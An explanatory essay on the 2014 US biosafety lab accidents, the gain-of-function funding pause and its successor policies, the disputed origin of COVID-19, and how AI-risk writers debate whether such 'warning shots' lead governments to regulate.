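# Biosafety lab accidents and gain-of-function research as an analogy for AI incidents

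## Laboratory accidents and the gain-of-function funding pause, 2014–2017

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Most of it is routine, and biologists use it to develop vaccines and study drug resistance. The dispute is over a small number of experiments that could make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. In 2014, after several accidents in its own laboratories, the US government stopped funding some of those experiments for three years. Writers on AI risk have since discussed the episode because it bears on whether scientific institutions make a narrow fix or change course after a near-miss, a failure that could have caused serious harm but did not.

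A narrow fix stops one failure from recurring in the same form but leaves the activity and its incentives as they were. A change of course makes a lasting difference to what work goes ahead, who may approve it or who oversees it. Four questions help to tell them apart: what did the authorities halt, who investigated, which rule changed, and did the change last? Who investigated matters because the agency at the centre of the 2014 accidents was also a national regulator of laboratories like its own.

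Laboratories that handle pathogens work at one of four biosafety levels. Level 1 is for low-risk microbes and requires no special containment equipment. At level 2, staff wear lab coats and eye protection and work behind self-closing, lockable doors. At level 3, a team described in Undark's magazine report *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research* wore respirators and two pairs of gloves. Level 4, for pathogens such as Ebola, may require full-body suits with their own air supply. US law separately restricts a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, called "select agents", to registered laboratories.

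### The accidents of 2014

On 5 June 2014, a scientist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) prepared samples from eight select agents, including anthrax, in a level 3 laboratory in Atlanta to test a faster way to identify bacteria. The samples had to be dead before they left for level 2 rooms, but they may not have been. The CDC (2014) reported on 11 July that the scientist had borrowed a procedure from colleagues who had checked it only on a bacterium that doesn't form spores. Anthrax forms spores, which are harder to kill. The CDC named the lack of a written plan reviewed by senior staff as the overriding cause. The supervisor had also asked for virulent strains when harmless ones would have worked.

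The lab discovered the error by chance. Two scientists looked at their sterility test plates after a day, saw no growth and released the samples. They meant to destroy the plates immediately, but one of them had trouble opening the steriliser door, so the plates went back into the incubator for another week. On 13 June the other scientist took them out and noticed anthrax growing on one. The CDC acknowledged that nobody would have discovered the incident if the door had opened.

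The scientists' report went to the agency's safety officials at once, but nobody was clearly in charge of the response for the first week, and some staff in nearby rooms learned of the danger by watching colleagues close and decontaminate laboratories. On 19 June, *As many as 75 scientists exposed to anthrax bacteria, CDC says* (Min, 2014) gave the agency's early public figure for the number of people possibly exposed. None of them fell ill, and after further tests the CDC judged actual exposure extremely unlikely, though not impossible.

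The same laboratory had made nearly the same mistake in 2006, when it shipped anthrax DNA that turned out to contain live bacteria. It responded by adding quality checks and requiring the principal investigator to sign for any select-agent DNA it sent out. The 2014 samples were protein extracts, and the scientist, who knew about the safeguard for DNA, assumed that proteins did not need it. The earlier fix was too narrow to cover this case, and possibly live anthrax left the laboratory.

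The influenza accident began earlier, in January, but the CDC's leaders heard of it only in July. On 17 January a scientist worked on two kinds of bird flu in a single morning: H9N2, which causes mild disease in poultry, and H5N1, which kills poultry and can kill people. Doing the work with the two viruses properly separated would have taken at least 90 minutes. According to the CDC's *Report on the Inadvertent Cross-Contamination and Shipment of a Laboratory Specimen* (2014), door and freezer records showed that the whole job, including a shower on the way out, took no more than 51 minutes. The scientist was hurrying to a noon meeting, and the division was under pressure to produce data for a World Health Organization vaccine consultation. The team had no approved written procedure for the work, and the scientist left no notes.

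A CDC laboratory accidentally contaminated a sample of H9N2 influenza with H5N1. On 12 March the CDC sent part of the sample to a Department of Agriculture poultry laboratory in Georgia, where chickens unexpectedly died. The poultry laboratory told the CDC on 23 May that H5N1 contamination was the cause, and the CDC team confirmed this the same day. The team's leader did not tell any superiors, reasoning that no reportable "release" had occurred because the virus had never left suitable containment. The official guidance was vague enough to allow that reading. Another CDC team kept some of the contaminated virus for a further month without knowing what it was. The CDC's leadership learned of the accident on 9 July, 47 days after the poultry laboratory's warning and nearly six months after the contamination.

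The CDC knows of no human exposure to the virus. This was partly luck, but federal rules also required enhanced level 3 containment for every foreign bird-flu virus, mild or deadly, so each laboratory that unknowingly handled H5N1 already had the right protection when the careful procedure failed.

By 2014, smallpox virus was supposed to exist in only two places, a repository at the CDC and one in Russia. On 1 July, a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) scientist clearing out a shared cold room on the National Institutes of Health (NIH) campus in Maryland opened 12 cardboard boxes that belonged to someone else. They held 327 vials from the 1940s to the 1960s, six of them labelled as smallpox virus. The FDA never learned who had made the vials (FDA, 2016). It had missed two obvious occasions to look for such material, when smallpox stocks were consolidated worldwide after eradication in 1980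 and when the select-agent programme began in 2003.

The scientist found the vials at about half past twelve, and the NIH official responsible for select agents heard about them at about half past five. A manager then carried the boxes across the campus by hand, contrary to federal packaging guidelines. The FDA later set up an electronic inventory, put one named person in charge of each storage unit, and promised unannounced audits. NIH appointed a panel of outside experts, whose chair, Bernard, reported no harm to anyone's health in *Report of the Blue Ribbon Panel*. The panel credited NIH with making "future incidents of this nature" less likely, which fits the definition of a narrow fix fairly closely.

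### What the CDC changed

The CDC closed both of the laboratories at fault and, on 11 July, halted all transfers of biological material out of its level 3 and level 4 laboratories. It also handed an investigation into the anthrax exposure to the Department of Agriculture "to avoid potential conflicts of interest", as the Lincoln Daily News (2014) reported. CIDRAP's *CDC probe of H5N1 cross-contamination reveals protocol lapses, reporting delays* lists the permanent measures that followed: an agency-wide director of laboratory safety, an internal biosafety working group and a panel of outside advisers. Most of the other reforms concerned documentation, such as written protocols and certificates that a sample is dead before it is moved.

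The CDC committed to looking for ways to lower the risk, and listed as possibilities reducing the number of laboratories, dangerous strains or staff working with select agents. These reductions would have changed which work went ahead.

The new system was tested within months, when the CDC disclosed on 24 December 2014 that one of its level 4 laboratories had sent the wrong Ebola samples to a level 2 room. A technician there might have handled live virus but did not become ill. The pathogen and the people were different from those in June, but staff had again sent material they believed was safe out of high containment, and nobody at the receiving end could tell otherwise.

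The problem was not limited to the CDC. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported 21 cases between 2003 and 2015 in which laboratories failed to kill dangerous pathogens completely; the select-agent regulators had counted ten. In 2017 it criticised the regulators' lack of independence from some of the laboratories they inspected. In most years since then, the regulators have received well over a hundred reports of "releases", a term that covers any escape from primary containment and usually means a possible exposure inside the building. We can't tell from these reports whether the reforms worked, because more honest reporting also raises the count. Infections would be a better measure. Undark cites a count of more than 300 laboratory-acquired infections, eight of them fatal, in the first two decades of this century, but most of that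 period came before the reforms.

On balance, the CDC's response looks wide-ranging but limited. The agency suspended some work, rewrote many procedures, and created a senior post to oversee safety. It then continued the same kinds of research, and its own division continued to police them.

### The ferret studies and the dispute over benefits

None of the three accidents involved gain-of-function research, but they led to a pause in some of it because scientists had been arguing about it since 2011.

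That year, two NIH-funded teams altered H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which respond to influenza much as people do. Yoshihiro Kawaoka led one team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and Ron Fouchier led the other at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands. About 600 people were known to have caught H5N1, and more than half of them had died, though some experts think this exaggerates the fatality rate. Fouchier called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

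The first dispute was over publication. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on research that others could misuse, at first recommended that journals leave out some details. The researchers then presented further data and clarified their results at a World Health Organization meeting, and in March the NSABB (2012) met again to consider revised manuscripts. According to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work*, it voted to publish both papers. Akst reports in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* that the controversy also led to a year-long moratorium on H5N1 research. In February 2013 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the parent department of both NIH and the CDC, introduced a special review for proposals expected to produce H5N1 that could pass between mammals by respiratory droplets,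 as Medical Xpress' *US government to announce new policies for dual use research* (2013) reported. The rule covered only the type of virus and route of spread that had prompted the controversy.

The underlying disagreement was about what such experiments are good for. Supporters argue first that knowing which genetic changes make a bird virus spread among mammals lets scientists watch for those changes in nature. Troy Sutton, a virologist at Pennsylvania State University, told Undark that the two teams had found different mutations with similar effects in the same viral protein. He said that researchers now examine that protein when a new H5N1 virus appears, and that viruses with the worrying changes get priority for risk assessment and vaccine development. Kawaoka has argued that his results showed why countries should stockpile bird-flu vaccine.

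Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, doubts that the findings carry over from the laboratory. He points to a drug-resistant influenza virus that had spread worldwide a few years earlier. It carried a mutation that had crippled the virus in laboratory experiments but became an advantage in the wild as the strain continued to evolve. Anyone who relied on the laboratory result would have been misled. Sutton replies that the effect on the virus's biology matters more than the particular mutation, and the agreement between the two ferret studies gives him some support. But both were laboratory studies, and neither shows what H5N1 will do outside the laboratory.

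The sceptics go further on vaccines. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, testified in the U.S. Senate's *Revisiting Gain of Function Research* (2023) that enhanced viruses contribute nothing to vaccine development, because companies make vaccines against pathogens that circulate in people. This slightly overstates the case, since public-health laboratories do prepare candidate vaccines against bird-flu strains that have not yet spread among people. The CDC's influenza team was doing related work on the morning of the H5N1 accident. However, those strains came from nature and did not have to be enhanced first.

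Scientists also disagreed about the size of the risk. In 2014, Lipsitch and a co-author used data on how often laboratory workers catch what they study to argue that each such experiment carries a small but real chance of starting a pandemic. They also argued that safer methods could supply much of the same knowledge. Prominent virologists replied that Lipsitch had misread the infection data, and Kawaoka said the alternatives were not good enough. Angela Rasmussen, a virologist at the University of Saskatchewan, has pointed out that none of the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air died. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who sat on the NSABB, agreed that a virus may lose virulence as it gains transmissibility but warned against counting on it. No one knows whether either virus could have spread among people.

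The 2014 accidents were evidence about one step of this argument, the likelihood of human error. Defenders of the research had pointed to strict containment, but some of the country's best-equipped laboratories had failed because staff rushed and made wrong assumptions, not because of faulty equipment. "Accident after accident has been the result of human mistakes," Lipsitch later said in Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*.

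The timing also helped the critics. In July 2014, Lipsitch and about twenty others, mostly academics, met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, just as the accidents were making news, and reporters called during the meeting to ask about them. One participant, the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall, told Undark there was a "huge luck element". Some participants wanted a moratorium, but the group settled on a call for rigorous assessment of risks and benefits, which hundreds of scientists signed. Hundreds also signed a rival statement from the group Scientists for Science that expressed confidence in existing safety standards.

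### The funding pause

On 17 October 2014 the White House announced a pause on new federal funding for projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible among them by the respiratory route (U.S. Government, 2014). Tests on naturally occurring viruses could continue unless they were likely to have the same result. An agency head could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security. In a Q&A the next month, the government said it was reconsidering the balance of risk and benefit because of that year's laboratory accidents (U.S. Government, 2014).

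The pause stopped work under federal contracts, but researchers with existing federal grants or private money were only asked to pause. NIH at first identified 18 projects. Some of its letters were too broad. The influenza researcher Stacey Schultz-Cherry told the NSABB that hers had stopped the surveillance of circulating viruses, as KCUR (2014) reported, and officials later told the NSABB (2014) that they had sent letters of clarification. Andrew Pekosz, a virologist at Johns Hopkins University, had to suspend all his laboratory work on ordinary seasonal influenza. Ebright, by contrast, complained to the Senate that at least seven of the 18 projects resumed almost immediately and that NIH had failed to identify others that met the definition. By the end of the pause, Francis Collins, the NIH director, put the total at 21 projects. Ten of them had received money through exemptions, so the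 pause only delayed them.

Officials had planned to spend six months getting advice and three writing a policy. To inform the NSABB's advice, NIH commissioned a risk-benefit study from Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, which spent eight months on it. Casagrande (2016) explained to the board in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* that his team measured how risk changes when researchers work with a modified virus instead of the natural one. The team assessed accidents, deliberate misuse and benefits separately. Such a comparison can show which experiments add the most danger, but not how much danger is acceptable. The report was about a thousand pages long, and Klotz (2015) protested in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* that outsiders had less than a month to comment. His commentary covered only the chapter on accidents.

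The NSABB took up its final recommendations in May 2016, nineteen months after the pause began. In *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), its working group concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies posed risks serious enough to need extra oversight, and advised an additional review of those studies before anyone funded them. In January 2017, the White House issued guidance along these lines and asked departments to design their own procedures (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

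### The P3CO Framework

On 19 December 2017, HHS published its *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017), and NIH (2017) lifted the funding pause the same day. The framework, known as the P3CO Framework after the guidance on "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight", replaced the 2013 H5N1 review and was no longer limited to named viruses. It defines a potential pandemic pathogen as one that is likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause significant illness or death. An enhanced one results from work that increases a pathogen's transmissibility or virulence. Pathogens that are found in nature or result from surveillance or vaccine production do not count as enhanced.

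Under this procedure, the funding agency, usually NIH, first judges the science and decides whether a proposal could reasonably be expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen. If so, it must refer the proposal to a review group at HHS, with members from fields such as biosafety, ethics, law and public health. The group applies eight criteria, including that the benefits to society justify the risks, that the laboratory can do the work safely, and that there is no equally effective but less risky way to answer the question. It can recommend funding, funding with changes, or no funding, and should recommend against a proposal that fails any of the criteria. The agency then decides whether to fund the work.

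Ebright objected that nothing in the framework's wording required the benefits to outweigh the risks. Lipsitch thought the test for safer alternatives was easy to pass, because some questions, such as whether a natural strain could evolve to become highly contagious, can be answered only by dangerous experiments. He thought it was harder to judge whether the answers were worth having. He still called the policy "a small step forward", and wanted the same limits applied to privately funded work, which the framework did not cover.

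Collins told reporters that the 2017 framework was "just a way of regularizing the process" NIH had used for exemptions, and that he did not see it as a particularly significant change. If he was right, the accidents had led to a temporary halt and then a formal version of existing practice. But this somewhat understates the change, because no department-level review of such proposals existed before 2013, and after 2017 one covered any pathogen that met the definition. Whether the framework amounted to a change of course depended on how often proposals reached the review group, and HHS lists four in all. The funding agency decided which proposals to send, and NIH had itself funded the ferret studies. The government has since rewritten its rules, most recently in July 2026.

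## COVID-19's disputed origin and the rules that followed

COVID-19 reopened the dispute little more than two years after the P3CO Framework took effect. The pandemic began in late 2019 in Wuhan, China. The city had markets that sold live wild animals, and it was also home to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, one of the world's leading centres for bat coronavirus research. Under the natural-origin hypothesis, the virus (SARS-CoV-2) spread from animals to people outside research. Under the lab-origin hypothesis, it escaped through a research-related accident. Such an accident need not have involved gain-of-function work, since researchers could have caught or released a natural virus they had collected.

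### Evidence from the market

In the usual natural-origin account, which Fortune (2025) summarised, the virus circulated in bats, infected another species such as raccoon dogs or civets, and then infected people who handled or butchered those animals at the Huanan Seafood Wholesale Market in Wuhan.

In 2022 the evolutionary biologist Michael Worobey and colleagues mapped the homes of 155 people who fell ill in December 2019. The homes clustered around the Huanan market in Wuhan, and patients with no known link to the market lived closer to it, on average, than patients with one. Critics reply that doctors were looking for cases linked to the market and so missed early cases elsewhere. That could explain why so many early patients had a link, but it explains less well why patients without one lived so near, unless doctors also searched hardest in the surrounding district.

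The earliest viral genomes fall into two groups that differ by two mutations. In a 2022 study, Jonathan Pekar and colleagues used simulations to argue that each group probably came from a separate jump from animals to humans. Two jumps would be hard to explain by a single laboratory accident. But the team later corrected an error in its code, which weakened the result, and other researchers still think a single introduction could explain both groups.

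The other kind comes from swabs that Chinese scientists took after the authorities closed the market on 1 January 2020. The virus was concentrated in the area where traders had sold live mammals, and some positive swabs also carried genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch and spread the virus. But an infected trader could have left the virus in the same places, and the biologist Jesse Bloom found that swabs with more raccoon-dog material did not tend to have more virus.

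### Evidence about the laboratory

The case for a lab origin starts with geography, because the bats that carry the closest known relatives of SARS-CoV-2 live in southern China and Southeast Asia, many hundreds of kilometres from Wuhan. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had collected such viruses for years, had combined parts of different ones, and had done some of this work at biosafety level 2. In 2018 it and the EcoHealth Alliance, a US nonprofit, asked the Pentagon's research agency to fund a project that included adding "cleavage sites" to bat coronaviruses. These sites can help a virus enter human cells. SARS-CoV-2 has one, unlike its closest known relatives, though more distant coronaviruses have evolved them naturally. The agency rejected the proposal, and nobody has shown that the work went ahead.

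Missing records add to the suspicion. The institute took its main virus database offline in September 2019 and later blamed hacking attempts. In 2020 NIH removed some early Wuhan sequences from its archive at the request of the Chinese researchers who had submitted them.

No one has found an animal that caught the virus before people did. In 2003, by contrast, scientists found the original SARS virus in market civets within months of identifying it. Supporters of a natural origin reply that the animals most likely to have carried the virus were gone before anyone tested them. Chinese scientists tested hundreds of samples from animals at the Huanan market and all were negative, but none came from a raccoon dog.

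The lab-origin case also has a gap, because there is no public evidence that the institute had SARS-CoV-2, or anything close enough to turn into it, before the outbreak. The nearest relative the institute is known to have studied differs from SARS-CoV-2 at more than a thousand points in its genome.

In May 2020 analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, listed what an accident with a modified virus would have required: access to a close relative of SARS-CoV-2, a system for altering coronaviruses, experiments with the human receptor that the virus uses, and lapses in biosafety. According to *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe*, an article by U.S. Right to Know, a nonprofit newsroom that has sued for records on the subject, the analysts judged that all these conditions were present in Wuhan. They did not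 conclude that a leak had happened, and they gave equal weight to a leaked modified virus, a leaked natural virus and natural emergence.

### What the official bodies and the experts concluded

US intelligence agencies have never agreed on the origin of COVID-19. In 2021 four of them and the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates their joint assessments, favoured a natural origin with low confidence. The FBI favoured a laboratory incident with moderate confidence, and the rest were undecided. "Low confidence" means the information is scant, fragmentary or open to doubt.

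Two agencies have since shifted towards a lab origin, both with low confidence. The Energy Department's shift became public in 2023. Scientific American's *Lab-Leak Intelligence Reports Aren't Scientific Conclusions* says the department had previously leaned towards a natural origin, while U.S. Right to Know's *Energy Department's lab-leak pivot likely not driven by new intelligence* says it had been undecided. The second account fits better with the official count in June 2023, which still had four agencies and the National Intelligence Council favouring a natural origin. In January 2025 the CIA also came to favour a research-related origin, but said that both explanations remained plausible. HealthDay's *CIA Now Backs Lab Leak Theory for COVID-19, but Confidence Remains Low* reported that the CIA had re-evaluated existing information and had no new intelligence. The Energy Department probably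 had none either, so the growing number of agencies favouring a lab origin reflects changes in judgement more than new evidence.

In June 2025, the World Health Organization's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens reported that the weight of the available evidence suggested spread from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. The group could neither investigate nor rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not supplied the information the WHO had requested, including hundreds of early patients' viral sequences, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan, and records of laboratory work and biosafety. The WHO's director-general said that all hypotheses remained open.

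Scientists also lean toward a natural origin. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a US think tank, published a survey in 2024 of 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other scientists from 47 countries. On average, they gave a natural origin a 77% probability and a research-related accident 21%. About one in five put the chance of something other than a natural origin at 50% or more. The respondents were not a random sample of the field, and many had not read the main documents cited for a laboratory origin, so the percentages are a guide to expert opinion rather than to the actual odds.

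On 18 June 2026 the outgoing US Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released nearly 400 pages of records, including the Livermore assessment. Her office's announcement, *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, treated a lab origin as fact and accused Anthony Fauci, who had led the NIH institute for infectious diseases, of manipulating the intelligence. The records don't support claims that strong. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, found that Fauci had attended an expert meeting, received a briefing and recommended scientists to consult, but did not find that he had steered an assessment. In a March 2020 email among the records, an analyst asked for "a very high threshold" before anyone blamed gain-of-function research.

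A CIA officer, James Erdman, had told the Senate a month earlier that managers altered or buried analysts' findings that favoured a lab leak. He acknowledged finding no explicit evidence of a coordinated cover-up, and the CIA called his testimony dishonest. The dispute over access to the records continues. *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* (Kamb, 2026) reports a retired officer's view that intelligence reports had stayed readable after redaction, which undercuts the government's claim that it can release no more.

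### What would settle the matter

A 2019 sample from a market animal or a wildlife farm would nearly prove a natural origin if it contained a close ancestor of SARS-CoV-2. The date matters because people have since infected many animals. The equivalent evidence for a lab origin would be a sequence, freezer record or notebook that placed such an ancestor in a Wuhan laboratory before the outbreak, or medical records of an infected researcher. Stored blood from Wuhan donors could help show when and where the virus first spread, though it might not show how it got there.

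Much of this evidence may no longer exist. Traders removed their animals and China shut down its wildlife farms early in 2020. The Chinese government controls any surviving records and has little reason to share them. Even full access might not settle the dispute. Clean laboratory records would not convince people who suspect they were edited, and failing to find an infected animal is weak evidence against an animal source when the animals most likely to have carried the virus are dead.

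### From the P3CO Framework to the 2024 policy

HHS lists only four projects as reviewed under the P3CO Framework. Two were the influenza programmes of Kawaoka and Fouchier, who led the ferret studies. HHS approved both in 2018, and the public learned of the approvals from a journalist the following year.

NIH never referred the EcoHealth Alliance's grant, which paid for some of the coronavirus work in Wuhan, for further review because it judged that the research was not reasonably expected to create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. Researchers funded by the grant then made a combined bat virus that sickened mice with the human receptor more than the original virus did. The combined virus was too distantly related to SARS-CoV-2 to have caused the pandemic. But whether the work got further review had depended on a prediction by the agency that wanted to fund it.

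Whatever its origin, COVID-19 exposed another weakness in the framework, which covered only pathogens that were both highly transmissible and highly virulent. *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens* argued in 2022 that COVID-19 killed fewer than 1% of the people it infected but still caused mass death because it spread so well. That autumn, the NSABB proposed in a draft that the framework also cover pathogens with lower fatality rates. Lipsitch told Zimmer and Mueller (2022) that the draft made "some important advances" but left a lot unaddressed. The board's final recommendations, in early 2023, kept the wider scope and called for ending the blanket exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work.

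In May 2024, the White House published its new policy, which merged the review of enhanced pathogens with separate rules on research that others could misuse. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a reprint from Science, attributes the change to the pandemic and to concern about the US-funded work in Wuhan. More experiments would need special review, though fewer than under a 2023 proposal that had alarmed many scientists. Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He thought it was much clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects.

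The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House 120 days to replace the policy. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that Lipsitch cautiously supported the order. Other experts found its wording vague and too broad.

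NIH then suspended 40 projects, according to a Science report that 虎嗅网 published in Chinese as *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics. Others studied antibodies and did not use pathogens directly. Meanwhile, the White House missed its September deadline for replacement rules. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The rules came almost eleven months late.

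### The policy of July 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bears the date 20 July, and the White House released it on 28 July. It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes in a biological agent:

1. making its effects more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules;
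2. weakening immunity to it or the effectiveness of a vaccine;
3. making it resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as serious damage to agriculture or an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals. The seven outcomes closely follow a list in the government's 2012 rules on research that others could misuse. Under those rules, they triggered a review, and only for research on 15 named agents and toxins, but now they can trigger a ban, whatever the agent.

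Much depends on the second condition, that an escape would have significant consequences for society. Making tuberculosis bacteria resistant to a drug plainly matches the third outcome but may not meet this condition. A footnote also asks reviewers to weigh any contribution to medical countermeasures against the possible harm. A lenient reviewer could use the footnote to approve an experiment like the ferret studies, while a strict one could ignore it and stop routine work on resistance.

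Research that only "could potentially" lead to one of the outcomes may go ahead after review by a new body that serves all the funding agencies. Its members will include specialists in biosafety, medicine, ethics and law enforcement. They will be publicly named and must have no conflicts of interest. The body should normally give its recommendation within 90 days. Applicants must show how they'll change the experiments to avoid every outcome on the banned list.

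Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, has presented this as the end of agencies reviewing their own work, which is only partly right because the agencies set up the review body, officials may sit on it, and the funding agency still makes the final decision. The scientists seeking funding and their institutions make the first judgement about whether a project needs review. The check on that judgement is new. Agencies must look for cases that applicants missed, and each year the review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements that declare a project outside the rules.

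A scientist whose project unexpectedly meets the definition must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. If the scientist fails to recognise and report such a result, the scientist or the institution can lose current federal funding, as well as eligibility for life-sciences grants for up to five years. The government may also treat one researcher's violation as the institution's.

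Privately funded research is the main gap in the rules. The U.S. Government concedes that stopping all such research would take "additional statutory action". An institution that receives federal life-sciences money must report dangerous work funded from other sources, but the policy only encourages it to stop that work. A company with no federal money doesn't have to report anything.

In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, Bhattacharya (2026) calls the policy a "paradigm shift" in federal oversight, backed by strong enforcement. ASPR, the HHS preparedness office, says in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* that the policy replaces several subjective policies with "a single, clear standard".

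Lipsitch, now at Stanford, finds the policy unclear. He told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the ways of implementing it "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy's purpose is "to put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease. She also points out that scientists do experiments because they often can't predict the results. This is a serious problem for a rule that punishes failure to recognise a forbidden result. ASM (2026), the scientific society formerly called the American Society for Microbiology, objects that the policy's broad categories will hinder the response to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign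 collaboration*, that he would rather see investment in safe facilities and training.

The tuberculosis projects support the critics' fear of overreach, though NIH suspended them under the 2025 order and the new review body could still release some. The body's decisions will matter more than the policy's wording, but they may not come soon. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, counts the deadlines from the day of release, which puts them at 26 October for the review body and 25 November for the agencies' guidance. There was no public sign of either by 5 December. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the suspended projects stay on hold until both exist. A separate draft from NIH (2026) would extend its laboratory safety rules to all biohazards, which is more relevant to the kind of accident that happened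 in 2014. Public comment on the draft closed in October.

### Uncertainty, delay and politics

The unresolved origin probably explains only part of the gap of more than four years between the start of the pandemic and the 2024 policy. The NSABB had begun re-examining the P3CO Framework in January 2020, but it paused the work during the emergency and resumed it in 2022. Scientists then objected that the proposals were too broad, which delayed the policy further.

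Changing the rules did not require knowing where the virus came from. DiEuliis and Giordano (2022), in *The Need for Modernization of Biosecurity in the Post-COVID World*, argued that the mere possibility of a leak justified a review of the rules, and the NSABB widened its definition because of what the virus had done, regardless of its origin. If anything, suspicion of the Wuhan research helped advance the 2024 policy.

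The dispute had a larger effect on who made the decisions. For years, gain-of-function research had been the subject of a technical argument among specialists. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* describes how opinion on COVID-19's origin came to follow party lines, and how virologists who had defended the research were sidelined. In 2025, the White House's official web page *Lab Leak* presented a laboratory accident as the pandemic's true origin. No new scientific finding explains why the administration scrapped the 2024 policy a day before it was due to take effect.

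Still, politics explains only part of the 2026 policy. Lipsitch and others had wanted tighter control since the ferret studies, and the list of outcomes was 14 years old. Without the change of president, the 2024 policy would presumably have come into force, with wider reviews and no general ban. The election led to the ban, the penalties and a year or more in which the old rules had gone and the new ones were not working. On paper, the 2026 policy changes course by altering which work can get federal money and who reviews it, but a later president could withdraw it as easily as Trump withdrew the one before it.

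## Does the record show that warnings fail? AI risk writers and their critics

Most of the AI writers who cite this history wrote before the July 2026 policy and thought governments had learned almost nothing from COVID-19. Some people expect governments that neglect AI now to take control of it after a "warning shot", an event short of catastrophe that shows a danger is real and might prompt action. The pessimists reply that COVID-19, which may have come from a laboratory, was a warning shot for dangerous biology and that governments wasted it.

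### An easy test

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, saw little reason to expect governments to control AI after a warning when they had not banned gain-of-function research after a pandemic that killed millions. In a LessWrong post, *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (So8res, 2022), he recalled urging people in early 2021 to work on pandemic policy as practice for AI. He thought a ban on gain-of-function research should be far easier to win than controls on AI, because governments often fund the research themselves and, as he saw it, only a few scientists who found it interesting really wanted it. AI has enormous commercial interests behind it, and the argument for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract. Yet the US government was still funding gain-of-function research, a global ban was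 far off, and advocates had achieved "approximately nothing".

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied under the post that COVID-19 is only one case. He added that governments are large and uneven, and can be bad at one task while managing a harder one. But he gave a sensible response to AI only about a 10% chance, and asked for research into the best counterexamples.

A commenter called Mau pointed to the slow spread of nuclear weapons. Mau argued that, without outside pressure, countries would have had much stronger reasons to build nuclear weapons than to enhance viruses, yet few have built them. Another commenter, LawrenceC, replied that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop the spread and could pressure smaller states. He added that nuclear weapons cost money to maintain, whereas AI makes money. Mau accepted much of this but thought an obvious AI disaster might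 give the United States and China a similar shared interest, and doubted that AI would need global cooperation, because a few countries control key steps in making advanced chips.

Other examples support the pessimists. Kaj Sotala remembered the researcher Anders Sandberg concluding that governments find it easy to ban things few people want, such as human cloning or chemical weapons, which are not very effective in modern war. By that rule, gain-of-function research should have been easy to ban, and AI will be very hard to ban. A government may also take a warning seriously and do the opposite of what the person who gave it hoped. When physicists told Western governments that an atomic bomb was possible, they hurried to build one.

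The commenter Vaniver thought that governments' failure at an easy task was surely evidence that they would fail at harder ones. Mau agreed that it was some evidence, but far too little to show that policy probably can't deliver what AI safety needs. Mau seems right. One failure is most informative about another when the two have the same cause, and some causes of this failure were specific to it, such as the disputed origin of the virus and the funding agencies' power to decide which projects got further review.

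Some critics thought Soares had misread how policy is made. Campaigners for a major reform normally expect to spend six to ten years on it and to fail several times first, but he was judging the effort less than three years after the pandemic began. The critics also asked what the "valiant effort" he described was, since few of them could name a campaign against gain-of-function research. One had worked on pandemic policy in Britain and found it fairly easy to influence the government. Soares had anticipated part of this objection. He accepted that advisers gain influence with seniority, but doubted that even senior ones have much effect. His defenders added that AI would require governments to do better than they ever have, so a record of ordinary successes would not be enough.

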